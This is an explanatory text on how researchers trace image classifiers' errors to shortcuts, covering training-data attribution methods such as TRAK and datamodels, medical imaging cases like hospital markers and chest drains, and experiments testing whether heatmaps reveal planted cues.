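In the X-ray example, an investigator would rank the training images by how much removing each one lowers the misdiagnosed patient's "sick" score. All 285 tagged images of sick patients tie for first, so the top 20 all have a tag. This is informative because only 5.7% of the sick patients have one. If nearly all of them did, as in the earlier hospital example, 20 tagged images in the top 20 could easily be a coincidence.

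The investigator can then look up where the tagged images came from. If the scanner was in an intensive care ward, nearly everyone it X-rayed was seriously ill, and the error comes from how the hospital collected its data. Checking the labels would not reveal this problem, since they could all be correct. The hospital needs to either add X-rays of healthy patients from the same scanner or crop out the tag.

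A search that takes less compute might give the same hint. The investigator runs every training image through the network once and lists those whose activations are closest to the failed image's. If the network represents the tag strongly, these nearest neighbours will have tags too. But the list shows only which images the network represents as similar. It could just as easily include the images of the 15 healthy patients with tags, which made the error smaller.

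How well similarity measures identify influential training examples seems to depend on the task. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple similarity measures matched influence functions on text classification. For image generators, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) found that a search by visual similarity returned plausible training images, such as skateboarding scenes for a skateboarding picture, but was relatively poor at finding images whose removal mattered. An investigator therefore can't judge an attribution method by whether its top results look right.

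### Datamodels and TRAK

Instead of calculating an effect from one trained model, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measured what happens across many. They trained networks on random subsets of a dataset and recorded how confidently each one classified a given image. They then fitted a linear function that predicts this confidence from the list of training images present:

predicted confidence = sum of w_i over all images i in the subset

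The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty that sets most of the weights w_i to zero. A large positive w_i means training image i supports the correct answer.

Researchers trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, using a random half of those images for each network. At 17 seconds per network, this takes about 59 days on one graphics processor. The same networks can be used to explain predictions for every test image, so the average computing time per explanation falls with each additional image.

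The researchers tested the weights by removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images and retraining. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. The researchers also looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal makes newly trained networks misclassify a given image on average. Such a group resembles a necessary explanation, with training images in place of obstacles. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough. Influence functions, nearest neighbours and another gradient method gave much looser estimates, the best of which was more than 600 images.

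TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, needs far fewer trained networks. It has five steps:

1. Approximate the trained network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients for each image.
2. Compress each gradient, which has as many numbers as the network has weights, by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Calculate the scores with a known formula for linear classifiers.
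4. Repeat this for several networks trained on random subsets and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero.

The formula in step 3 is

scores = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where φ(z) is the compressed gradient for the image under investigation and Φ contains those of all the training images. Q multiplies each training image's score by one minus the probability that the network gives its correct label, so images the network has learned well count for little. The inverse in the middle does the work of H⁻¹. On CIFAR-10, TRAK predicted the effects of changing the training set about as well as datamodels and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

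Both methods describe the average behaviour of networks trained the same way. An incident involves one particular network, and a retrained copy can behave differently. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore holds the starting weights and the order of the images fixed, then works backwards through every training step to calculate each image's influence exactly. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained the network, the method's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

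Each prediction needs its own backward pass, which takes about as much compute as training. This is practical for a single incident but not for an audit of thousands of errors. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by combining many predictions in each pass and estimating the individual influences from the combinations.

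A harder requirement is that training must be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an image's weight only slightly changes that image's influence. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that the validity of the results depends on the training recipe. Developers can often build a smooth version of their procedure, but if they did not use it to train the network that failed, the explanation will describe a different network.

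### Removing the images behind a shortcut

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used TRAK to choose which training images to delete. One of their tasks was to label photographs of celebrities "young" or "old". Young women and old men made up 40,000 of the 50,000 training images, so gender was a shortcut for age. For each training image i, they averaged its TRAK scores over the validation images of each group g and combined the averages:

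A_i = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) × τ(g)_i / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

Here τ(g)_i is the average score for group g, and ℓ_g is the model's loss on that group, so the groups with the highest loss count most. The researchers deleted every image with a negative A_i and trained a new model.

This requires group labels for the validation images. A second version, Auto-D3M, does without them. For each class, it finds the main direction in which the validation images' TRAK scores vary and splits the images into two groups along it. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the three image tasks:

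| Task | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M | Best method using all group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Blond or not | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 90.6% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

On the age task, D3M reached this result by deleting about 10,000 images, while balancing the groups at random would mean deleting 30,000. Deleting the same number of images as D3M at random helped less, so the gain came from the choice of images and not just from a smaller training set.

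The gain still doesn't prove that the deleted images hurt the model by linking age to gender. The images with the worst scores included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows, and many were mislabelled. Deleting all the images in the five worst such subgroups raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%. So some of the failures may have come from wrong age labels, which need a different correction.

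Jain and colleagues also tried Auto-D3M on ImageNet without specifying a shortcut. It divided photos of tench, a kind of fish, into those with people and those without, and worst-group accuracy improved in the four classes they tried to repair. But each class had only 50 test images, and a person still had to work out what the images in each group had in common.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a simpler method. He reasons that a network uses a shared rule to classify images that fit the shortcut but memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. The method applies the same disturbance to every training image and records which answers change. Rebalancing the training data based on those changes raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to Auto-D3M's 81.0%, with only two runs of the network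 per image. The method does not estimate which images caused an error, so, as with HUDD, a gain after retraining does not confirm a diagnosis.

Other recent work attributes failures to regions within training images or to stages of training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the responsible pixels within influential training images. In a test with a planted shortcut, a model misclassified a sheep as a cow, and the method highlighted a red patch in the most influential training image. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) scores whole stages of training, which could help when one company trains a model and another adapts it. In tests on data that included X-rays, its scores correlated well with the effect of skipping a stage.

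### Fragile scores and group effects

Influence functions become less reliable as networks grow. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that their estimates were fairly accurate in small networks, often wrong in ResNet-50 and very imprecise on ImageNet. The quality of the estimates depended on the network's depth and width and on the test image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the reason still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates. Validation is difficult because retraining from a new random start can change a prediction more than removing one image does.

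Small changes to the image the model failed on can also alter the ranking of training examples. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) calculates that, in a simple network, this sensitivity grows with the number of input values, and photographs have many. An investigator who has only a recompressed copy of the image may therefore blame the wrong training examples.

Adding up single-image scores can badly underestimate a group's combined effect. In the X-ray example, removing 270 of the tagged sick patients leaves 15 sick and 15 healthy patients with tags, so the "sick" score for a tagged image falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The sum of the 270 separate estimates predicts a fall of only 0.045, a tenth of the true effect. Each estimate is small because the model can still learn the same rule from the other images when only one is removed. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy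 of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that such sums often rank groups well on real data even when the predicted sizes are far off, but also showed that this is not guaranteed.

Retraining without the suspected group is the better test if the investigator chooses the group carefully. Removing all 285 tagged sick patients would leave only healthy patients with tags, and the new model could learn that a tag means health. Removing 270 of the tagged sick patients would also make the disease rarer in the training data, which could lower "sick" scores whether or not the tag matters. To control for this, the investigator can compare the results with those from removing 270 untagged sick patients instead, training several models each way to account for random variation.

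These methods all require the training images, and most also require the original training procedure. Outside investigators seldom have either. Even the developer may have only part of the data. For example, a hospital supplier might adapt a public network that someone else trained on images from the web. The supplier could then trace an error to its own X-rays, but not to a shortcut the network had already learned.

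## Shortcuts found in medical imaging models

The hospital tag in the earlier examples is invented, but real networks have learned to use very similar marks. Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and ways of labelling images, and any of these differences can leave traces on an X-ray that predict a disease without being signs of it. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021 and involve older networks, but they are still worth studying because the researchers tested their suspicions by means other than a heatmap. Most of the models were built for research, so the cases show how shortcuts arise but can't tell us how common they are in commercial products.

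Many of these studies measure accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the same 0.5-to-1 measure used in the earlier tests with photographs of bird feeders and graffiti. Here, the AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it, counting ties as half.

### Pneumonia and hospital markers

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from patients too ill to leave the ward, and its labelling software also counted reports that mentioned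 pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They kept the Indiana images as an external test set, meaning images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (external) | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone, which is suspicious. Pooling them adds comparisons between patients at different hospitals, and a network can get most of those right by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH about 80% of those without. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, there is therefore a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. Ranking images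 by hospital alone puts these pairs in the right order. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. This ranking uses no information about the lungs, yet its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

The mix of hospitals may have inflated the first AUC, and this may explain the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana better than a loss of skill does. The network's AUC within each of its own hospitals was slightly lower than 0.815. Indiana also had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

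The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. These heatmaps explain the hospital classifier, so they do not show that the pneumonia network used the same cues.

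A controlled experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each group with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, then trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
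| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

All four unequal divisions raised the AUC on the hospitals used in training and lowered it in Indiana. Indiana had few cases, so the differences between its results are uncertain, but the pattern is what we would expect if the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The heatmap showed one cue to the hospital, and altering the training data showed that such cues affected the diagnosis.

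Using images from only one hospital does not remove the risk. Another network correctly sorted all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai into ward and emergency department images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered how the network told them apart only by looking through the images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

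### Hip fractures and matched patients

An investigator without images from another hospital can sometimes rearrange the existing test set so that the suspected cue no longer predicts the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018) for a model trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai.

The model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same image features, the researchers could identify the scanner almost perfectly, and could tell with an AUC of 0.79 whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority. Hospital records such as the department and the scanner predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image. The X-rays therefore contained information about hospital factors that predicted fractures better than the model did.

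For each of the 207 fracture images in the test set, the researchers chose a comparison image without a fracture from a patient with similar records. Suppose 80% of images with a fracture and 20% of images without one come from the same scanner. A model that predicts fractures from the scanner alone would have an AUC of 0.8. If 80% of the comparison images also came from that scanner, the model's AUC would fall to 0.5.

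| How the researchers chose the comparison images | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

When the researchers matched all the variables, the model did no better than guessing. Matching only age and sex would have revealed almost no problem. The researchers used no heatmap. Their test depended entirely on detailed hospital records, so it would have missed any cue that nobody had recorded.

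The model was also a weak fracture detector from the start. It received images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and the researchers reduced each one to ten numbers, which may have removed the fine detail of a break. They ran the matching test on a second model, developed by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. That model received a close-up of the hip joint at much higher resolution. But the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match, so the test was less demanding.

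Later summaries sometimes distort this case. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites it as an example of the scanner predicting hip fractures "with perfect accuracy", but the near-perfect result was for recognising the scanner from the X-ray.

Badgeley and colleagues also showed why a shortcut can be a problem even when it improves accuracy. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may treat the model's warning as separate evidence, although the warning may partly reflect the same fall. When the researchers combined the model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both together.

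Training a network to outline the fracture may make it less reliant on such cues than training it to label a whole image. Badgeley and colleagues inferred that the developers of OsteoDetect, a fracture detector authorised in the United States, had taken this approach. They relied on the device's public description and did not test it for shortcuts.

### Chest drains and a radiologist's review

Some shortcuts come from medical practices that are similar everywhere, so testing a model at another hospital may not expose them. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space around it. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain. Zech and colleagues warned that a network could learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

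*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports signs that a network trained on the NIH's public X-rays relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and missed cases and noticed that many of the missed patients had no drain. The researchers then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

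| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 60% |

The AUC for all cases was 0.87, which does not show the weaker result for untreated patients. (The three AUCs can't all come from the same images, because an 80:20 mix of the two groups would give about 0.91.) The radiologist recognised the pattern without a heatmap, and also knew that the patients without drains were the ones in danger, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

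A simple clustering algorithm could have led the radiologist toward the same finding. When the researchers grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, 17% of the images in a group with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. The same procedure was much less useful on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

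A difference in accuracy does not prove that the network used the drain, because an untreated pneumothorax might be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that its classifiers gave pneumothorax a higher score when a drain was present, in men and women and in patients with and without the disease. The patients without the disease are the most informative, because a more visible pneumothorax cannot explain their higher scores. A more direct test would be to add a drain to an X-ray or remove one, leaving everything else unchanged.

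*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main experiment on a second collection, partly because the labels in the NIH collection include patients who have already had treatment. In the second collection, a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that the Adelaide hip model, which had passed the matching test, detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures are hard to see, which can explain the lower rate without a shortcut.

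### COVID-19 and the limits of external tests

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 NIH images without the disease. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models because the same training instructions can produce different models by chance.

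The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first collection, although the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. The researchers considered other explanations, but the loss persisted with simpler networks and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

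The external test revealed a problem but did not identify its cause. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers labeling left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. The researchers then trained a generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it often changed the markers and the image borders too.

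A generator trained this way shows how two collections differ, whether or not a classifier uses those differences. The researchers therefore ran the classifiers on the generated images, and the classifiers usually gave the new label. This confirmed that the changes included cues the classifiers used, but not whether those cues were in the lungs, the markers or both.

The researchers made that separation by editing one feature at a time. They swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with the effects of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. They tested shoulder position similarly. The last column of the table is based on the p-values they reported.

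| Edit | Effect on the predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put the other image's marker on the COVID-19 image | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Put the COVID-19 image's marker on the other image | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Move the shoulders to the top corners of an image without COVID-19 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

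These results are for individual images, so they do not give the average effect of a marker, but they show that a medically meaningless edit could greatly change the model's output. The heatmaps had suggested where to look, and the edits confirmed that the markers affected the output.

DeGrave and colleagues also explain why good results on an external test set would not have shown that the models were free of shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones, and the difference in patients' positions appeared in both collections. Some of the performance that remained on the external test may therefore also have come from shortcuts. Since performance had already fallen by half on that test, the researchers conclude that only a minority of the original performance reflected the disease. They inferred this from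 several experiments and did not measure it directly.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington Allen School, 2021). Later work suggests that whether a collection contains shortcuts depends heavily on how people assemble it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used models that each test for one kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast separated the COVID-19 images from the others in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals, but those collections could still contain cues the models weren't built to detect, such as shoulder position.

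A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found no clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites shortcut learning as a major reason. It presents software that checks large image collections for problems before training and suggests which images a person should inspect.

### Ink and plasters on skin images

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole before removing it, so ink can indicate that a doctor was worried. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues studied how such markings affect melanoma detection. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) describes how a network meant to separate harmless moles from melanomas rated several harmless moles as more serious when there were markings beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly labelled harmless, fell significantly.

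Finding this shortcut depends more on knowing how clinics work than on having a heatmap. Someone who knows about the ink can compare a network's predictions with and without it, ideally on photographs of the same mole.

Whether ink is a useful cue also depends on what the model has to classify. The 2021 study did not exclude images with markings. Its network had to distinguish two kinds of melanoma, so there were no harmless moles to misjudge, and all the patients needed surgery. The researchers therefore thought the markings were probably less of a problem, but acknowledged that doctors might outline the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often.

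*Ensuring medical AI safety* describes image collections in which plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles, so a network learns to treat a plaster as a sign that a mole is harmless. This could lead the network to miss a cancer, whereas ink may lead to an unnecessary operation.

In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues again used generated images to audit classifiers, this time in dermatology and with physicians examining the images. Generated images can show which changes alter a classifier's answer, but a dermatologist has to judge whether a change in colour or texture has any medical meaning.

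### Predicting diet from knee X-rays

In all the cases so far, the image also contained real signs of the disease. Hill and colleagues (2024) chose a task where the image almost certainly contained no real signs of what the network had to predict. They trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided eating refried beans, as *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) recounts. The network was moderately accurate, and its predictions came with spurious heatmaps.

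A network can reach moderate accuracy on such a task just by recognising the clinic. Suppose two clinics each X-ray the same number of patients, and 60% of patients at one clinic avoid beans, compared with 40% at the other. A network that recognises only the clinic would predict bean avoidance with an AUC of 0.6.

A heatmap for the network predicting whether someone avoids beans might highlight the knee joint, the edge of the bone or the corner of the film. Nobody would accept the joint as the reason someone avoids beans, but if the network had been predicting future knee pain, the same heatmap would have looked like good evidence that it was reading the joint correctly. An investigator could find out what the network used by matching the patients by clinic, scanner, sex and weight, as in the hip study, and seeing which match removes the network's advantage.

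### Newer searches for medical shortcuts

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to make these investigations depend less on lucky observations. One approach is to cover the part of the image that should matter and see whether the network still works. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested several kinds of medical image this way. It found strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. For photographs of the back of the eye, used to detect glaucoma, the accuracy figures showed no sign of a shortcut. However, *Mask of Truth* warns that a network may still use the wrong feature inside the right region, as in the earlier example of contrast inside the lungs.

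Hospitals more often compare a model's accuracy across groups of patients, such as men and women. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this works only for recorded properties, and that patient files rarely include small differences in how a scanner produces an image. The usual alternative is to cluster the model's internal features, but training tends to remove variation that doesn't help with the model's task, so those features may not separate the images by the property that causes the errors.

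Once someone has found a few suspicious images, software can help find the rest. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) fit a concept vector to the known examples and score every other image by

bias score = h · a(x)

where h is the concept vector and a(x) is the list of activations for image x. With the earlier tag vector (0.6, 0.8), an X-ray with activations (4, 3) scores 4.8, and one with activations (1, −1) scores −0.2. A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects the labels, and the software fits the vector again. It can also produce a heatmap of the score itself, which shows where in the image the ruler, plaster or pacemaker is.

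This would shorten the kind of work Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did when they recorded chest drains by hand. Pahde and colleagues applied the method to skin images, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. They report that they identified and reduced both real and planted shortcuts in older convolutional networks and in vision transformers.

Medical judgement is still needed to decide whether a cue is a shortcut and to recognise when a vector combines a shortcut with valid evidence. It is not obvious, for example, whether a pacemaker is a shortcut when the patient's heart may be enlarged. Pahde and colleagues give an example of a combined vector, in which a network represents the colours of a dangerous mole together with natural variation in skin tone. Some images with a high score would then show only the mole colours, which are valid evidence.

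Generated images can also test for confusion between diseases. *RoentMod* (2026) adds signs of a single disease to normal chest X-rays and then runs existing models on the edited images. The models' scores often rose for other diseases too. The models may have learned which diseases tend to occur together and used one as a shortcut for another. The scores could also have risen because some diseases, such as pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, can look alike on an X-ray, or because the generator added signs of a second disease along with the first. A radiologist could help rule out this last possibility by examining the edited images without knowing which disease the generator was meant to add.

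## Tests of whether explanations reveal a shortcut

In most of the medical cases, somebody suspected a shortcut before testing for it. Nobody had a complete list of the cues the networks had learned, so nobody could tell how many the heatmaps had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial cue to the training images with one label, check that the trained model relies on it, and test whether an explanation reveals it.

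A fair test of how well explanations expose unknown shortcuts also has to hide the shortcut from whoever uses them. This matters because methods for detecting bias in medical images often depend on knowing the bias in advance, as *Mask of Truth* points out.

An explanation prevents harm only if it shows the shortcut, a person notices the shortcut, and that person makes the right decision, such as keeping the model out of use. Suppose the shortcut appears in 90% of explanations, people notice it in half of those, and 60% of the people who notice it decide correctly. The explanation then works in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% of cases. In this invented example, an experiment that measured only the first step would make the method look more than three times as useful as it is. Published experiments seem to contradict one another partly because they measure different steps.

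### Planting a tag, stripes or blur

In 2020, Julius Adebayo and three other researchers reported that some heatmaps could reveal a background planted in pictures of dogs. They assumed that the investigator already knew about the background. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) also tested cases where the investigator does not know about the shortcut.

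The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming ten breeds of dog. In each task, they planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background as a cue that appeared with only one label. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images labelled "pre-puberty".

The researchers then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They took images without the cue that a model had not given the label j, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to j:

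spurious score = P( f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

If adding the tag changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" (called "flawed" below) if it scored above 0.85 for a planted cue, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every label.

These thresholds make the comparison clear, but they exclude models that rely only partly on a cue. A weak shortcut, such as the padding around the aeroplane photographs, is presumably harder to see in an explanation than the shortcuts in this experiment.

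### Whether the shortcut appears in a heatmap

Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image. They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

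They made these comparisons, among others:

| Situation | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known tag | The flawed model's heatmap of a tagged image, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | The heatmap reveals the tag |
| Unknown tag | The flawed and normal models' heatmaps of an image without a tag | The flawed model looks normal |
| False alarm | The normal model's heatmap of a tagged image, and the ideal heatmap | The heatmap highlights a tag that the model ignores |

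The second comparison represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without one. The results for the hand X-rays and the dogs were:

| Task and method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
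| Dogs, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

An investigator who knows about the tag can usually see it in the flawed model's heatmap, but it also stands out in the normal model's. On the dog photographs, the two models' heatmaps were about equally similar to the ideal one, and with plain gradients the normal model scored higher. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on the tag. Removing the tag would be a much better test, because the normal model's answer should hardly change.

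Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for both the known tag and false alarms. It failed the randomisation tests, so it may highlight the tag mainly because the tag has sharp edges.

The results for the unknown tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the flaw. The guided backpropagation results fit this conclusion, because the heatmaps of the flawed and normal models looked much alike. For the other three methods, however, the two models' heatmaps did look different, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 across all three tasks, which is weak by the researchers' own scale.

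This difference would not necessarily alert an auditor. Two normal models trained from different random starts can also produce different heatmaps, so the figures are not evidence about the tag until they are compared with that variation. An auditor also usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. Even an odd-looking heatmap would not identify the cause, because the tag is not in the image.

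The heatmaps performed worse on the blurred backgrounds. Even when the researchers knew about the blur, similarity to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.35. An appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays under a differently named measure. It is unclear how the two measures relate, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the general finding has independent support from a 2021 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, which also found heatmaps ineffective for cues that people cannot readily see.

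To confirm a suspected visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise using an image that contains the cue and computing the heatmap for the label the cue predicts. If the tag predicts "pre-puberty", a heatmap for "late puberty" may not show the tag.

### Concept scores and influential training images

The researchers also tested TCAV, which scores how sensitive a label is to a user-supplied concept. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores revealed the shortcut. When they used only the six medical concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between the flawed and normal models.

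The medical scores may have differed, but they did not clearly reveal the shortcut. TCAV did not detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it, but it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

The ACE method tries to avoid the need to name concepts by cutting images into segments and treating the segments as concepts. It can report the tag as a concept only if the segmentation separates the tag from the rest of the picture. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, this happened in only 25% of the images, and the segmentation was ineffective for stripes and blur.

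Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, gave a different result. When a test image contained the planted cue, more of the flawed model's top-ranked training images also contained it. This held for all three cues, including the blur. But the investigator has to choose a test image with the cue and then recognise what the top-ranked images have in common.

One common measure of quality was misleading. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images share the test image's label, on the assumption that a good model relies on similar examples. Every tagged training image had the label "pre-puberty", so relying on the tag made the ranking look more consistent, and the flawed models scored better than the normal ones.

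### A classifier that reads explanations

Comparing heatmaps by their appearance may underestimate how much information they contain. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained a classifier to tell from an explanation alone whether it came from a flawed model. They used simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each cue, the procedure was:

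1. Train 100 flawed and 100 normal networks from different random starts.
2. Compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train the classifier to separate the two groups.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The score is the share of explanations that the classifier assigns to the right group, so guessing would give 50%. The idea comes from information theory. If both groups are equally large, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

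lowest loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the two groups of explanations are. If the groups are identical, D is 0 and the classifier can do no better than guess. If they don't overlap at all, D is 1 and the loss can fall to 0. The trained classifiers were not accurate enough for their losses to estimate D reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

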